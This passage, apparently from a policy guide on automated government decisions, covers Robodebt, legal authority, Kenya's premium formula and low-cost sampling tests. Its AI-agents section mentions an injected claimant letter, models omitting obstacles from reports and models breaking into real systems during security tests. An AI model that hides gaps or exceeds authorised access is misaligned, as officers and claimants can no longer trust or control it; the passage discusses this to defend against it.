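- Any legal advice on that point should go with the proposal to Cabinet, along with a statement of whether the government's central legal office agrees with it.
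- Departments should finish draft legal advice within three months, or record why they have not.

The inquiry also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues in Social Services while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal and later became prime minister. The commission referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

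### What Australia has paid and changed since

Besides refunding or cancelling the debts, the government paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The whole package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start individually assessed ones in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). A September 2026 law stops these payments from counting as income and reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill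 2026*, 2026).

Legal reform has been slower. Since February 2025 federal officials have had to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, as the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* explains. The inquiry also asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and the government agreed to do so, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In July 2026 it was still only assigning the work on a framework to the Attorney-General, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in September, but her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support it.

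In August 2026 the Australian parliament passed a law authorising more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says the automation powers cover administrative tasks such as processing claims, and that the agency running the scheme must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Brennan and colleagues, writing in May about the bill as introduced, found much wider powers. The bill let the agency's head automate decisions that call for discretion or judgement, which they believe no Australian law had expressly allowed before.

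Robodebt had no legal basis, whereas the disability law may provide one so broad that it hardly limits the agency. An act that lets a computer exercise discretion makes the decision lawful, but it does not enable the computer to judge what a disabled person needs. Officials who have this power still have to decide which uses are sensible.

### When advice counts as a decision

Courts in Australia and the European Union have considered what counts as a decision, and they would not settle the question by what a ministry calls the computer's output. Ministries often answer questions about authority by saying that the computer only advises.

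In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had told a taxpayer by letter that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the office later said he still owed most of the interest. An official had entered details into a template that generated the letter, but had never decided to cancel the interest. The Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter was not a decision, because someone must reach a conclusion in their mind as well as express it. The dissenting judge thought this requirement was out of date because agencies increasingly use machines to make decisions.

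If a ministry's software stops a payment and no officer has considered the case, *Pintarich* suggests there may be no valid decision. This can also harm claimants, because the ministry could disown a favourable letter and because appeal rights usually depend on there being a decision. The usual remedy is to settle the question in legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises Australian officials on preparing legislation, says a system needs express legislative authority if it makes decisions under an act. The act must also name a responsible person, usually by position, and treat the system's decisions as that person's own.

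In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. EU law restricts such decisions and requires safeguards for the people they affect. The case began when a lender refused a woman, and she asked SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, arguing that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

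A ministry under EU law therefore cannot avoid those restrictions by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. The ruling does not bind governments elsewhere, but Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 contains a similar right. Australia's aged-care system shows how a tool meant to advise can end up making the decision. Human assessors collect facts about an older person, and a tool then sets the level of funding. iTnews reports that assessors could not override it even when someone's health had worsened, and that people had made 834 requests for internal review.

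A ministry can meet the concerns in both rulings in one of two ways. It can have an officer make the decision, with enough time, information and power to disagree with the software, or it can rely on an act that makes the software's output the decision and names who answers for it. If officers accept 997 of every 1,000 recommendations, the recommendations may be excellent or the officers may not be reading the files. The ministry should find out which before it says that the software only advises.

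### Policy made through settings

Even when the law is clear about who decides, someone can change the outcome by adjusting the software. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) quotes an engineer who helped build the formula that sets health insurance premiums for Kenyans. The engineer said that when revenue estimates came in, the government asked whether the formula could have a "higher yield". This account comes from one unnamed person and does not establish that anyone changed the formula.

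In an invented example, the law sets the premium at 3 percent of income, and the formula estimates that a household earns 20,000 shillings a month, so the household pays 600 shillings. If an engineer multiplies every estimate by 1.1, the household pays 660 shillings, and a million such households together pay another 60 million shillings a month. The legal rate is still 3 percent, so parliament does not vote on the increase.

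David Khaoya, who was an economist at Palladium, a consultancy that the US aid agency funded to advise Kenya's health ministry, described another such choice to the reporters. He said the designers could classify poor households correctly and undercharge the rich, or classify the rich correctly and overcharge more of the poor. According to him, the government chose to overcharge more of the poor because they could appeal, while a rich person would never complain of paying too little. That argument depends on an appeals system that poor people can use. The choice is also a political one about who pays, much like setting a tax rate, and it belongs with a minister who can defend it in public.

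Kenya published its formula in the official gazette in March 2024, but in mathematical notation and without listing the household facts it used. The reporters obtained the list only after complaining to Kenya's Ombudsman. Consultants delivered revised code in September 2024, but the health authority said in November 2025 that it was still using the old version. The reporters could not establish whether anyone had ever used the revised code.

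A government may have good reasons to want more revenue, and somebody has to choose the settings of every formula. An official can tell policy from maintenance by asking whether a change would alter what anyone pays or receives. A change that would do so needs the same signature and publication as a new premium rate. An engineer can do maintenance, such as moving the database to a faster server, without asking a minister.

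### The authority record

A ministry can settle most of these questions on one page before launch. The record below is for the example ministry with a million claimants, which wants software to find people whose income is too high for the benefit they receive.

| Entry | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 14 of the Benefits Act allows the ministry to stop a payment if the claimant's actual monthly income is above the limit. It does not allow estimates. |
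| Role of the software | Compares registers and lists cases for review. It cannot change a payment. |
| Deciding officer | The district benefits officer, who reads the file, may reject the software's suggestion and signs the reasons. |
| Who may change settings | The director of benefits, in a dated and published order. The vendor carries out the order and may not make changes of its own. |
| Who may suspend the system | The director or the deputy on duty, without needing the consent of the vendor, the donor or the minister. |

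The law has to allow the method as well as the purpose. In Robodebt, the law allowed the government to recover overpayments but not to establish them by averaging. A government lawyer should therefore see a worked example, such as the casual worker's A$26,000, alongside the relevant section of the act. This check requires no knowledge of machine learning, so it is one of the easiest for a government with little evaluation capacity.

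The record names positions so it stays valid when people change jobs, but the ministry also needs a current list of who holds each one. If the director's post is vacant and there is no deputy, nobody can suspend the system.

Officials who were prepared to mislead Cabinet could have filled in a form falsely. The ministry can make this harder by attaching the original legal advice, having a lawyer outside the ministry countersign the form, and sending a copy to the national auditor. Publishing the record also helps, because claimants and their lawyers can then compare it with what happens in their cases. Few agencies do this voluntarily. iTnews reports that Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

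### Which instruction prevails

Staff and programmers will still receive instructions that conflict. A ranking tells them which to follow, and the ministry's lawyers can adapt this one to the country's own constitution:

1. The constitution and acts of parliament, as the courts interpret them.
2. Regulations that an act allows a minister to make.
3. Written directions from the minister or the head of the ministry.
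4. Circulars, manuals and orders changing the software's settings.
5. Contracts, donors' project documents and the vendor's instructions.

A lower-ranked instruction can fill a gap left by a higher-ranked one but cannot contradict it. If an act allows 90 days for renewing papers and a circular allows only 30, the software must allow 90. A donor's project plan may include a target of removing 50,000 ineligible people from the benefit rolls, but that target gives no officer the power to stop a payment. An instruction given by telephone does not count until the caller puts it in writing. A junior official may find it hard to tell a minister this, but a published rule makes it easier.

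If two offices of equal rank disagree and the act names one of them, that office decides. If it names neither, the ministry should ask the attorney-general or the cabinet office for a written ruling. In some countries, a tribunal decision formally settles only the case in question. Even there, a ministry that keeps losing on the same point should regard its authority as unclear in every similar case until it has appealed successfully or changed its method.

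### What to do when authority is unclear

When a case remains unclear, the software should by default take no adverse action, refer the case to a named officer and log the reason. A case is unclear if the authority record does not cover it, if instructions of equal rank conflict, or if the software lacks a fact that the law requires. Someone who already receives a benefit should continue to receive it at the present rate.

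Under this default, the casual worker's averaged income could have led to a letter but not to a debt. If she didn't reply, her case would have gone to an officer, who could have asked her employer for the payslips. The log entry would have read "actual fortnightly income not known". Thousands of identical entries would have shown managers that the method was the problem.

The default lets some fraud through, and the cost can be estimated. Suppose the ministry pays each recipient $20 a month and a monthly run produces 3,000 unclear cases, a tenth of them fraudulent. Continuing all the payments for one more month would give $6,000 to 300 people who are not entitled to it, while stopping them all would withhold $54,000 from 2,700 people who are. If a dollar wrongly paid matters as much as a dollar wrongly withheld, stopping the payments does less harm only when more than half of the cases are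 fraudulent.

Organised fraud can pass that mark. If 400 new claims all name the same bank account, most of them are probably false, and another month's payments could be impossible to recover. The default restricts only the software, so the officer can still stop the payments the same day if the act allows it, and the software can put the group at the top of the officer's list. Better still, the ministry can write a rule for such cases in advance, such as holding first payments to a shared account for five working days. Once that rule has a legal basis and appears in the record, those cases are no longer unclear.

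The default could also overwhelm the office. At half an hour each, 3,000 referrals a month take 1,500 hours, or the work of about eleven people. But many of those cases will have the same cause. If 2,400 of them come from one ambiguous circular, the director can resolve them all with one written ruling, and the other 600 need about two people. If the queue still grows, the ministry should run fewer reviews. It will find less fraud, but it recovers no money from reviews that officers don't have time to finish.

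The default works badly when doing nothing causes harm. A newly widowed woman who applies for a pension has no existing payment to continue, so she receives nothing while her case waits for an officer. The ministry needs a deadline for new applications, after which it makes a provisional payment or sends the case to a more senior officer. Similarly, if a health insurer cannot tell which premium applies to a family, it can charge the lowest one and should not let the clinic turn the family away until an officer decides.

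### Assistants and AI agents

A language-model assistant can receive conflicting instructions in one conversation. The vendor has told it how to behave, an official types a request, and the claimant's file may contain a letter that says "approve this claim immediately". The companies that develop the models publish rules about whose instructions should prevail. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product with the model, then those of the user. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes a broadly similar but less rigid order, and calls the business that deploys the model the operator. Under both documents, the model should treat instructions it finds in a file, an email or a web page as information, not orders.

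These rules can give a ministry's contractor more authority over the model than the ministry has. If the contractor writes the operator's instructions and the director of benefits uses the same chat box as everyone else, the model should generally follow the contractor when the two conflict. The ministry should therefore write or approve the operator's instructions and treat any change to them as a change of settings under the authority record. Even then, the model cannot reliably determine whether a user is the director or a clerk, or whether a circular it is given contradicts section 14. Both companies expect their models to respect the law, but neither set of rules can establish which office in a particular country holds a disputed power.

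Models also do not always follow their instructions. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had decided not to release a model, partly because it had trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that its newer models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product greatly reduced these omissions.

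A gap that an AI agent doesn't mention could be more dangerous for a benefits office than an open refusal. Suppose an agent reviews a widow's pension and cannot find her husband's death certificate. If its summary doesn't mention this, the officer may think that the agent checked the certificate, or that the widow never sent one. The ministry should not depend on the agent to report the gap. Ordinary software can compare the file with a list of required documents and hold the case until an officer deals with anything missing.

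Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows why written limits are not enough. In four incidents, its models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on. Cutting the connection would have kept the models out of those systems whatever they believed.

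A ministry can apply the same principle by limiting what the agent's account can do. The instruction "never stop a payment" works only if the model obeys it, whereas an account without access to the stop function cannot stop a payment even if the model tries. The agent might be allowed to read the pension register, but not health or police records, and to write only to a queue of drafts. An officer would then use their own login to change a payment. The database, not the agent, should keep the log, and the director should be able to disable the account within minutes.

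Even with these limits, an agent that can read the register can reveal what is in it, and an officer who approves 200 drafts with one click leaves the decisions to the software. But a ministry with no AI specialists can check the most important limit itself by having a clerk create a fictitious claimant, log in with the agent's permissions and try to stop that claimant's payment.

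## Testing a system with few staff and little data

A ministry can learn a lot about an AI system without employing a data scientist. Before testing anything, it can work out what the vendor's figures would mean for its claimants.

Suppose a vendor offers a ministry with a million claimants a system for finding people who are not entitled to their benefit. The base rate, here the share of claimants who are ineligible, is 2 percent, or 20,000 people. The vendor says, truthfully, that the system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of eligible claimants.

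| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Entitled | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 people the system flags, 49,000 (73 percent) are entitled to what they claim. The vendor could still advertise 95 percent accuracy, because the system classifies 949,000 of the million people correctly. Most flags are wrong because entitled claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so the 5 percent of entitled claimants who are flagged outnumber the 90 percent of ineligible claimants who are.

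An official can repeat the calculation for any system with one formula:

share of flags that are correct = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of ineligible people the system catches, and w is the share of entitled people it wrongly flags. In this example, w would have to fall from 5 percent to about 1.8 percent for half the flags to be correct.

The formula also shows why a product can do well in a demonstration and badly in use. If the vendor tested its system on 500 fraudulent and 500 honest cases, it would have flagged 450 fraudulent cases and 25 honest ones, and 95 percent of its flags would have been correct. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the test cases were fraudulent. A ministry can also make a system more useful by running it only on claims that are more likely to be ineligible. If it ran the system on 10,000 claims that share a bank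 account with another claim, and a fifth of those were ineligible, the system would flag 1,800 ineligible people and 400 entitled ones, so 18 percent of the flags would be wrong.

Few ministries know their base rate. Past investigations usually overstate it, because officers investigated people who already looked suspicious. To find the real rate and check the vendor's percentages, the ministry has to pick cases at random and establish the truth about each.

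### How many cases to check

The precision of a sample depends on how many cases staff check and hardly at all on the size of the population. A sample of 300 cases is about as precise for a million claimants as for 50,000.

By the rule of three, if staff check n randomly chosen cases and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. With 300 clean cases, the limit is 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 clean cases in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The rule applies only when staff find no errors, and one error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Even after 300 clean cases, the ministry could be wrongly flagging nearly 10,000 people.

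If errors are common, the ministry will want to estimate how common. The number of cases it needs is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

In this formula p is a guess at the error rate, e is the margin the ministry can accept, and 1.96 is the constant that gives 95 percent confidence. To measure a rate of around 10 percent to within 3 percentage points, staff must check 384 cases. If they find 38 errors, the rate is about 10 percent and probably lies between 7 and 13 percent. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many cases.

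Often the ministry only needs to know whether a district is doing acceptably or badly, and for that it can use a much smaller sample. Manufacturers devised lot quality assurance sampling in the 1920s to accept or reject batches of goods, and health programmes in poor countries adopted it in the 1980s. India's programme against insect-borne diseases surveys 19 people in an area and counts coverage there as satisfactory if at least 13 of them have received the service (Rath and Solanki, 2019, *Review of Lot Quality Assurance Sampling, Methodology and its Application*).

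The numbers 19 and 13 follow from two thresholds. An area where 80 percent of people are covered has only a 7 percent chance of failing the test, and an area where 50 percent are covered has only an 8 percent chance of passing. Areas in between may pass or fail. Rath and Solanki warn that a pass supports only the conclusion that coverage is at least 50 percent, and that managers often misread it as proof of 80 percent. Closer thresholds require larger samples. Telling 80 percent from 70 percent takes 156 people per area, which in their example is nearly half of all the women a typical Indian health centre could survey.

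*Improved assessment of mass drug administration and health district management performance* (Maroto-Camino, Hernandez-Pastor and colleagues, 2019) describes how the method worked in Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the governments were handing out medicine against a parasitic disease. According to official records in Mozambique, 95 percent of people in the surveyed districts had taken it. Surveyors interviewed 19 people in each of 21 areas, 399 in all, and the weighted result was 72 percent. Four districts failed the test, and health teams went back to treat people again. The surveyors had four days' training, each area took about three days, and the district teams could do the analysis in Excel.

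A benefits ministry can test flags the same way. Suppose it decides that at least 80 percent of flags should be correct and that 50 percent would be unacceptable. It draws 19 flagged cases in a district, checks them through home visits and stops using the system there if fewer than 13 flags are correct. The system in the example would average about five correct flags in 19 and would have roughly a one in 5,000 chance of reaching 13, so 19 visits would be enough to show that it falls short.

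The small sample works here because the flaw is large. Nineteen visits without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 15 percent, so the method is a poor way to find rare mistakes. *Guidelines for Field Surveys of the Quality of Medicines* recommends the method for a similar purpose, as a cheap first step before deciding whether a full survey is needed.

### Drawing the right samples

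The ministry learns much more by sampling flagged and unflagged claimants separately than by drawing a single sample from all claimants. If it visited 384 people drawn from the whole million, only about 26 would have a flag.

If staff check 384 flagged cases, they will find about 103 correct flags and know the true share to within about 4 percentage points. A sample of unflagged cases is less informative because the system missed only 2,000 ineligible people among 933,000, or about one in 470. Staff who check 300 unflagged cases will probably find none or one. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 9,330 missed cases, so the system could be catching anywhere from two thirds of ineligible people to all of them. A ministry with few staff can therefore measure wrongful flags with little work, but it can't closely check a vendor's claim that the system catches 90 percent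 of fraud. This gap is tolerable because wrongful flags cause most of the harm.

A poverty formula harms the poor households it classes as not poor. These households are not flagged and receive no payment, so a ministry that visits only recipients will find households that were wrongly included but none that were wrongly excluded. The World Bank therefore suggests periodic surveys of a representative sample of the population, to check that the households a model selects are poor and that the others are not.

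National averages can also hide a group that the system treats badly. Suppose a tenth of claimants speak a minority language and often appear in the registers under two spellings. If the system wrongly flags 23 percent of them and 3 percent of everybody else, the overall rate is still the 5 percent the vendor promised. A sample of 384 entitled claimants would include only about 38 from the minority, too few to estimate their rate reliably. The ministry should draw a separate sample for any group it has reason to worry about, such as people with disabilities, recent migrants or residents of a district that digitised its records late.

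Samples of 19 suit this purpose well. With 20 districts, the ministry would make 380 visits. At the pace of the Mozambican survey, one visitor in each district could finish in three days. Each district then gets its own pass or fail. The ministry can also combine the district results into a national estimate by weighting each one by the district's number of flagged claimants.

Staff should draw the cases at random from the whole district. Visiting 19 flagged people in one village is quicker, but they may all have been flagged because of the same clerk's typing mistake, in which case the ministry has in effect checked only one case. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* notes that the usual calculation assumes a simple random sample. A spreadsheet's random number function is enough, as long as someone other than the vendor runs it.

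### Establishing the right answer

Old case files cannot supply the correct answers for testing the software, because they contain the office's past mistakes. Someone has to check each sampled case afresh, and the cheapest reliable way to do this depends on what the software is used to determine.

Record linkage can often be checked from documents. If the software has matched a pensioner and a car owner as the same person, a clerk can compare their identity numbers, photographs and birth dates, or telephone both of them. Checking eligibility rules that depend on income usually requires a visit. The visitor should check the fact that the law names, such as actual monthly earnings, by asking for payslips, an employer's confirmation or mobile money records. Checking a poverty formula takes hours, because the visitor has to ask what the household ate, bought and grew. If the ministry is small,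 it may do better to pay the statistics office to add the ministry's questions to a survey already under way.

The visitor should not be the caseworker who handled the file, and should not know whether the software flagged the person, since a flag makes an ambiguous fact look suspicious. People will answer more frankly if the visitor can promise that the visit will not by itself stop their payment.

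Some people will not be at home. In the drug survey, interviewers telephoned or came back in the evening, and if they still could not reach the person, they moved on to a neighbouring house. But being away was also the most common reason for missing the medicine, so these replacements probably made coverage look better than it was. Replacing people in a benefits check could likewise make the software look more accurate than it is, because a labourer who follows the harvest is both hard to find and likely to have confusing records. The ministry should count the people it could not reach and calculate the result twice, first as if the software was right about all of them and then as if it was wrong. If the two results lead to different decisions, the ministry has to try harder to find these people.

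The checks will sometimes be wrong, and *Adapting Lot Quality Assurance Sampling to accommodate imperfect diagnostic tests* points out that the standard sampling tables don't account for this. Suppose visitors reach the wrong conclusion in one case in ten. A district where 80 percent of the flags are correct will then appear to have 74 percent correct, and its chance of failing the 13-out-of-19 test will rise from 7 percent to about 20 percent. To estimate how often its visitors err, the ministry can send a second visitor to every tenth household and compare the two answers.

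### Kenya's health insurance formula

Kenya's Social Health Authority has used a proxy means test since October 2024 to set premiums for households without payslips. By law the premium is 2.75 percent of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month, but about 83 percent of workers have informal jobs and no reliable record of what they earn. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) reports President William Ruto's announcement that the scheme had 33.7 million registered members in November 2026.

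Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that rebuilt the formula with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, describes how it works. In 2021 the national statistics bureau surveyed 17,000 households, recording what they owned and how much they consumed. The formula uses 43 facts from that survey, including the sex of the household's head, the material of the roof, the source of drinking water, the type of toilet, and whether the family has a radio or a bicycle. A method called linear regression sets the weights. Towns and the countryside have separate formulas, each of the form:

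ln(C) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

C is consumption per person, each x is one of the 43 facts written as a number, and each b is a weight. The logarithm, ln, keeps a few very rich households from dominating the result. It also makes each weight roughly a percentage change, so a weight of 0.10 for a radio would raise the estimate by about 10.5 percent.

Africa Uncensored illustrates the result with an invented couple who farm a small plot in Murang'a County, have two children and earn 11,000 shillings a month. In its simplified version, a phone adds 2,970 shillings to their estimated income, electricity adds 2,139 and a radio adds 1,234, while an iron roof subtracts 1,710. The estimate comes to 18,500 shillings, so at 2.75 percent they would pay 509 shillings a month instead of the 303 based on their actual income. They have had a poor harvest, but this does not change any of their answers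 on the form.

Regression makes errors of this kind systematically. In effect, it gives each household the average consumption of similar households in the survey. If 100 rural families have the same walls, toilet and radio, they all receive the same estimate, even though some have a son who sends money home and others have just paid for a funeral. That estimate is too high for the poorest families and too low for the richest. The formula can identify a poor family only to the extent that its poverty shows in the 43 facts.

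The size of the distortion depends on the fit, or R-squared, which is the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains. With a fit of 1, predictions would be perfect, and with a fit of 0, every household would get the same estimate. Lighthouse Reports measured 0.66 for the urban formula and 0.46 for the rural one, in line with similar formulas elsewhere. Because the formula works in logarithms, if a household's consumption is some multiple of the typical household's, its predicted multiple is, on average, roughly the true multiple raised to the power of the fit. The table applies this rule.

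| True consumption, compared with a typical household | Average urban prediction | Average rural prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 63 percent | 73 percent |
| The same | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Double | 158 percent | 138 percent |

On these figures, a rural family with half the typical consumption would pay about 45 percent too much, and one with double the typical consumption would pay about 31 percent too little. The rule is only approximate, but an official who knew only the formula's fit could have done this calculation before the launch. A newer survey would update the weights, but it would not remove the distortion unless it also improved the fit.

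To measure the errors directly, Lighthouse Reports fitted the formula to 80 percent of the surveyed households and tested it on the rest. The formula overestimated the consumption of 80 percent of the poorest households and was right about only 16 percent of them. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. It placed 39 percent of the poorest 40 percent of households above that group, a rate called the exclusion error. It also placed more than half of the poorest quarter too high.

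The formula is better than chance, since a lottery that put 40 percent of households in the poor group would miss 60 percent of those who belonged there. Its error rate is also not unusually high for a proxy means test. A report for Australia's aid agency, cited by Lighthouse Reports, found exclusion errors of 44 to 71 percent in four countries. But an error rate that a country might accept for a one-off cash grant is harder to defend for a compulsory charge that families must pay to get treatment.

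The formula was also more likely to miss a poor household if it had electricity, was mostly female, lived in a richer county or had a head who had finished secondary school. In one surveyed household, an elderly farmer and his wife sometimes skipped meals. Their covered toilet, their radio and the farmer's year of vocational school helped to raise their estimate, and their premium under the formula would have been more than two and a half times the correct amount.

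All these error rates come from the journalists' reconstruction of the formula. The authority disclosed the survey, the variables and the type of formula but not the weights, and it may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results in ways the journalists could not copy. The journalists also tested the formula on answers collected by trained interviewers, whereas families register through an online form and may describe their homes differently. But the reconstruction fits the survey about as well as a similar model in a working paper co-written by at least one of the system's early developers, and any regression with this fit would show the same compression towards the middle. Consultants had also warned the authority before launch that the formula would probably miscalculate what poor households should pay. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction of the error is fairly certain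 unless a later adjustment cancels it.

The authority says it makes such an adjustment. According to its statement in Nairobi Leo, it groups households with similar incomes, charges the lowest rate in each group, and uses a lower-bound estimate for each household. It also says the old insurance fund was unfair, because a worker who earned 10,000 shillings paid a flat 500, or 5 percent, while a high earner paid well under 2 percent. It admits that no data system is flawless and refers families who feel overcharged to its appeals process. Nyambura (2026), *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reports the authority's claim that 92 percent of informal households have a premium of 850 shillings or less.

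The lower-bound estimate is the best part of this defence, because it would reduce every premium and the reconstruction does not include it. The 92 percent figure is much weaker, because it measures what families are charged and not what they earn. A family with an income of 10,000 shillings owes the minimum of 300, but it would still count among the 92 percent if the formula charged it 850. The new system has also not clearly lightened the burden on informal workers. By the authority's own figures, more than half of the assessed households must now pay over 500 shillings, which is more than the old, voluntary flat fee.

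A sample survey could settle the dispute. The authority could visit 19 informal households in each of Kenya's 47 counties, 893 in total, to test whether at least 80 percent of informal households in each county were paying no more than the law requires. The combined results would give a national estimate. The authority would need its premium records and interviewers who can measure income or consumption, but it would not need to reveal the weights.

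The low number of people paying is worrying, but it doesn't test the formula, because people may stop paying when the premium is too high, when hospitals turn them away or when they feel well. The figures come from Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* (August 2026). In July, Ruto had announced plans to drop means testing from university funding, and allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator called for the same reasoning to be applied to health insurance.

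Dropping the formula would not by itself make it easy to find the poor. In an earlier Kenyan scheme that paid for poor families' health insurance, some counties chose the families with a proxy means test and others relied on local leaders. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) found that chiefs and politicians influenced the lists, eligible families were left out, and many of those enrolled never knew they were. Only 48 percent of the 882,291 enrolled households completed the required biometric registration. The brief recommends combining methods, for example by covering everyone in a drought-prone area or everyone over 70, and asking communities to check the formula's results elsewhere.

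### Running the system silently first

In a silent trial, the software processes real cases as they arrive, but officials decide them as before, without using its output. Testers later compare the software's answers with the correct ones. The trial takes staff time but can't harm a claimant, and it tests the software on the local data it will have to handle.

A system can perform very differently on local data than in the vendor's tests. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC, a measure of ranking in which 0.50 equals guessing, was 0.90 during development. When the researchers ran it silently on new patients, without showing doctors the results, the AUC fell to 0.50. Had the hospital gone live straight away, doctors would have received advice no better than guessing. The researchers found that the new infants differed in age and in which side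 was blocked, and that the hospital had changed its image format. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

A benefits ministry can run its own trial in six steps:

1. Measure how often caseworkers get the same decision right without the software.
2. Write down the pass mark, such as 13 correct flags out of 19 in every district.
3. Have the vendor freeze the version, so that the software under test is the one that will go live.
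4. Run it each month on live cases and store the results where caseworkers cannot see them.
5. Draw samples of flagged and unflagged cases and check them.
6. Compare the results with the pass mark, and do not launch the system if it fails.

It matters that a ministry sets the pass mark before testing, because if it sees the results first it will be tempted to choose a mark that they meet. The World Bank also advises setting the mark in advance, and comparing the system with the best available alternative rather than with perfection.

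In the running example, the ministry would find about five correct flags out of 19 in the first district it checked, before any letters went out. The vendor might then raise the cut-off so that the system caught only 60 percent of ineligible people but wrongly flagged only 0.2 percent of the others. That would give 12,000 correct flags and 1,960 wrongful ones, so 86 percent of flags would be correct. The ministry would have to test the new setting on a fresh sample, because software adjusted to fit old cases will do well on them.

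Silent trials have no standard procedure, even in medicine, where they are most common. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found that methods varied widely and that some trials used measures with no clinical value. Because officials never see the output, a silent trial also cannot test whether they would follow bad advice or ignore good advice, as the health workers in Kenya and Nigeria often did.

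### Launching in stages

The ministry can find out how people respond only by letting some of them use the system. It can start with one district or a few officers, check everything, and extend the system only when the results justify it.

Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network where the trial by Agweyu and colleagues took place, introduced its assistant in this way, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Officers could ask the first version for advice by pressing a button. Penda's quality team drew 100 of these cases at random and scored the advice in each from 1, for actively harmful, to 5, for outstanding. It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, so it judged none of the advice in these 99 cases harmful. It could not score the remaining case because the notes had too little detail.

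The audit found no harmful advice in 99 cases, so by the rule of three the true rate is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The clinics saw over 1,000 patients a day and officers used the tool in about 60 percent of visits, so the audit could not rule out as many as 18 pieces of harmful advice a day. This was a sensible reason to continue the test, but not to end the checks. Penda's own staff also scored the cases, and several of the study's authors work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

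The second version checked every visit automatically and interrupted the officer with a red warning when it detected a serious problem. Testing with staff revealed faults that no accuracy figure would have shown. Closing one red warning could set off another check before the officer had finished typing, causing a chain of irrelevant warnings. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red warnings too often, so Penda loosened that threshold. It then gave the tool to about half its clinicians, which let the researchers compare them with the rest. Among those who had it, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning, though some may only have learned what to write to avoid a warning.

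A government can also loosen oversight in stages as the system handles more cases. Suppose a health ministry lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions. A physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. If the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, even an undetected mistake is unlikely to be serious.

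The number of cases reviewed limits how much each stage can prove. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate is probably below 3 percent, and if there are still none after 500, it is probably below 0.6 percent. That may be low enough for acne cream but would not be for insulin. Each stage also needs an error limit. If the physician corrects eight of the first 100 prescriptions, reaching 100 cases does not justify loosening the review.

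The adjusted system would produce about 700 flags in each of the benefits ministry's 20 districts. In the first district, officers could investigate all of them while payments continue, recording how often they agree with the flag and how long each case takes. If the results meet the pass mark, the ministry could extend the system to five districts and then to the rest. As the system expands, the ministry may reduce the number of cases that a second person checks. An officer should still decide every case, however many correct flags the system has produced.

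### Testing language models

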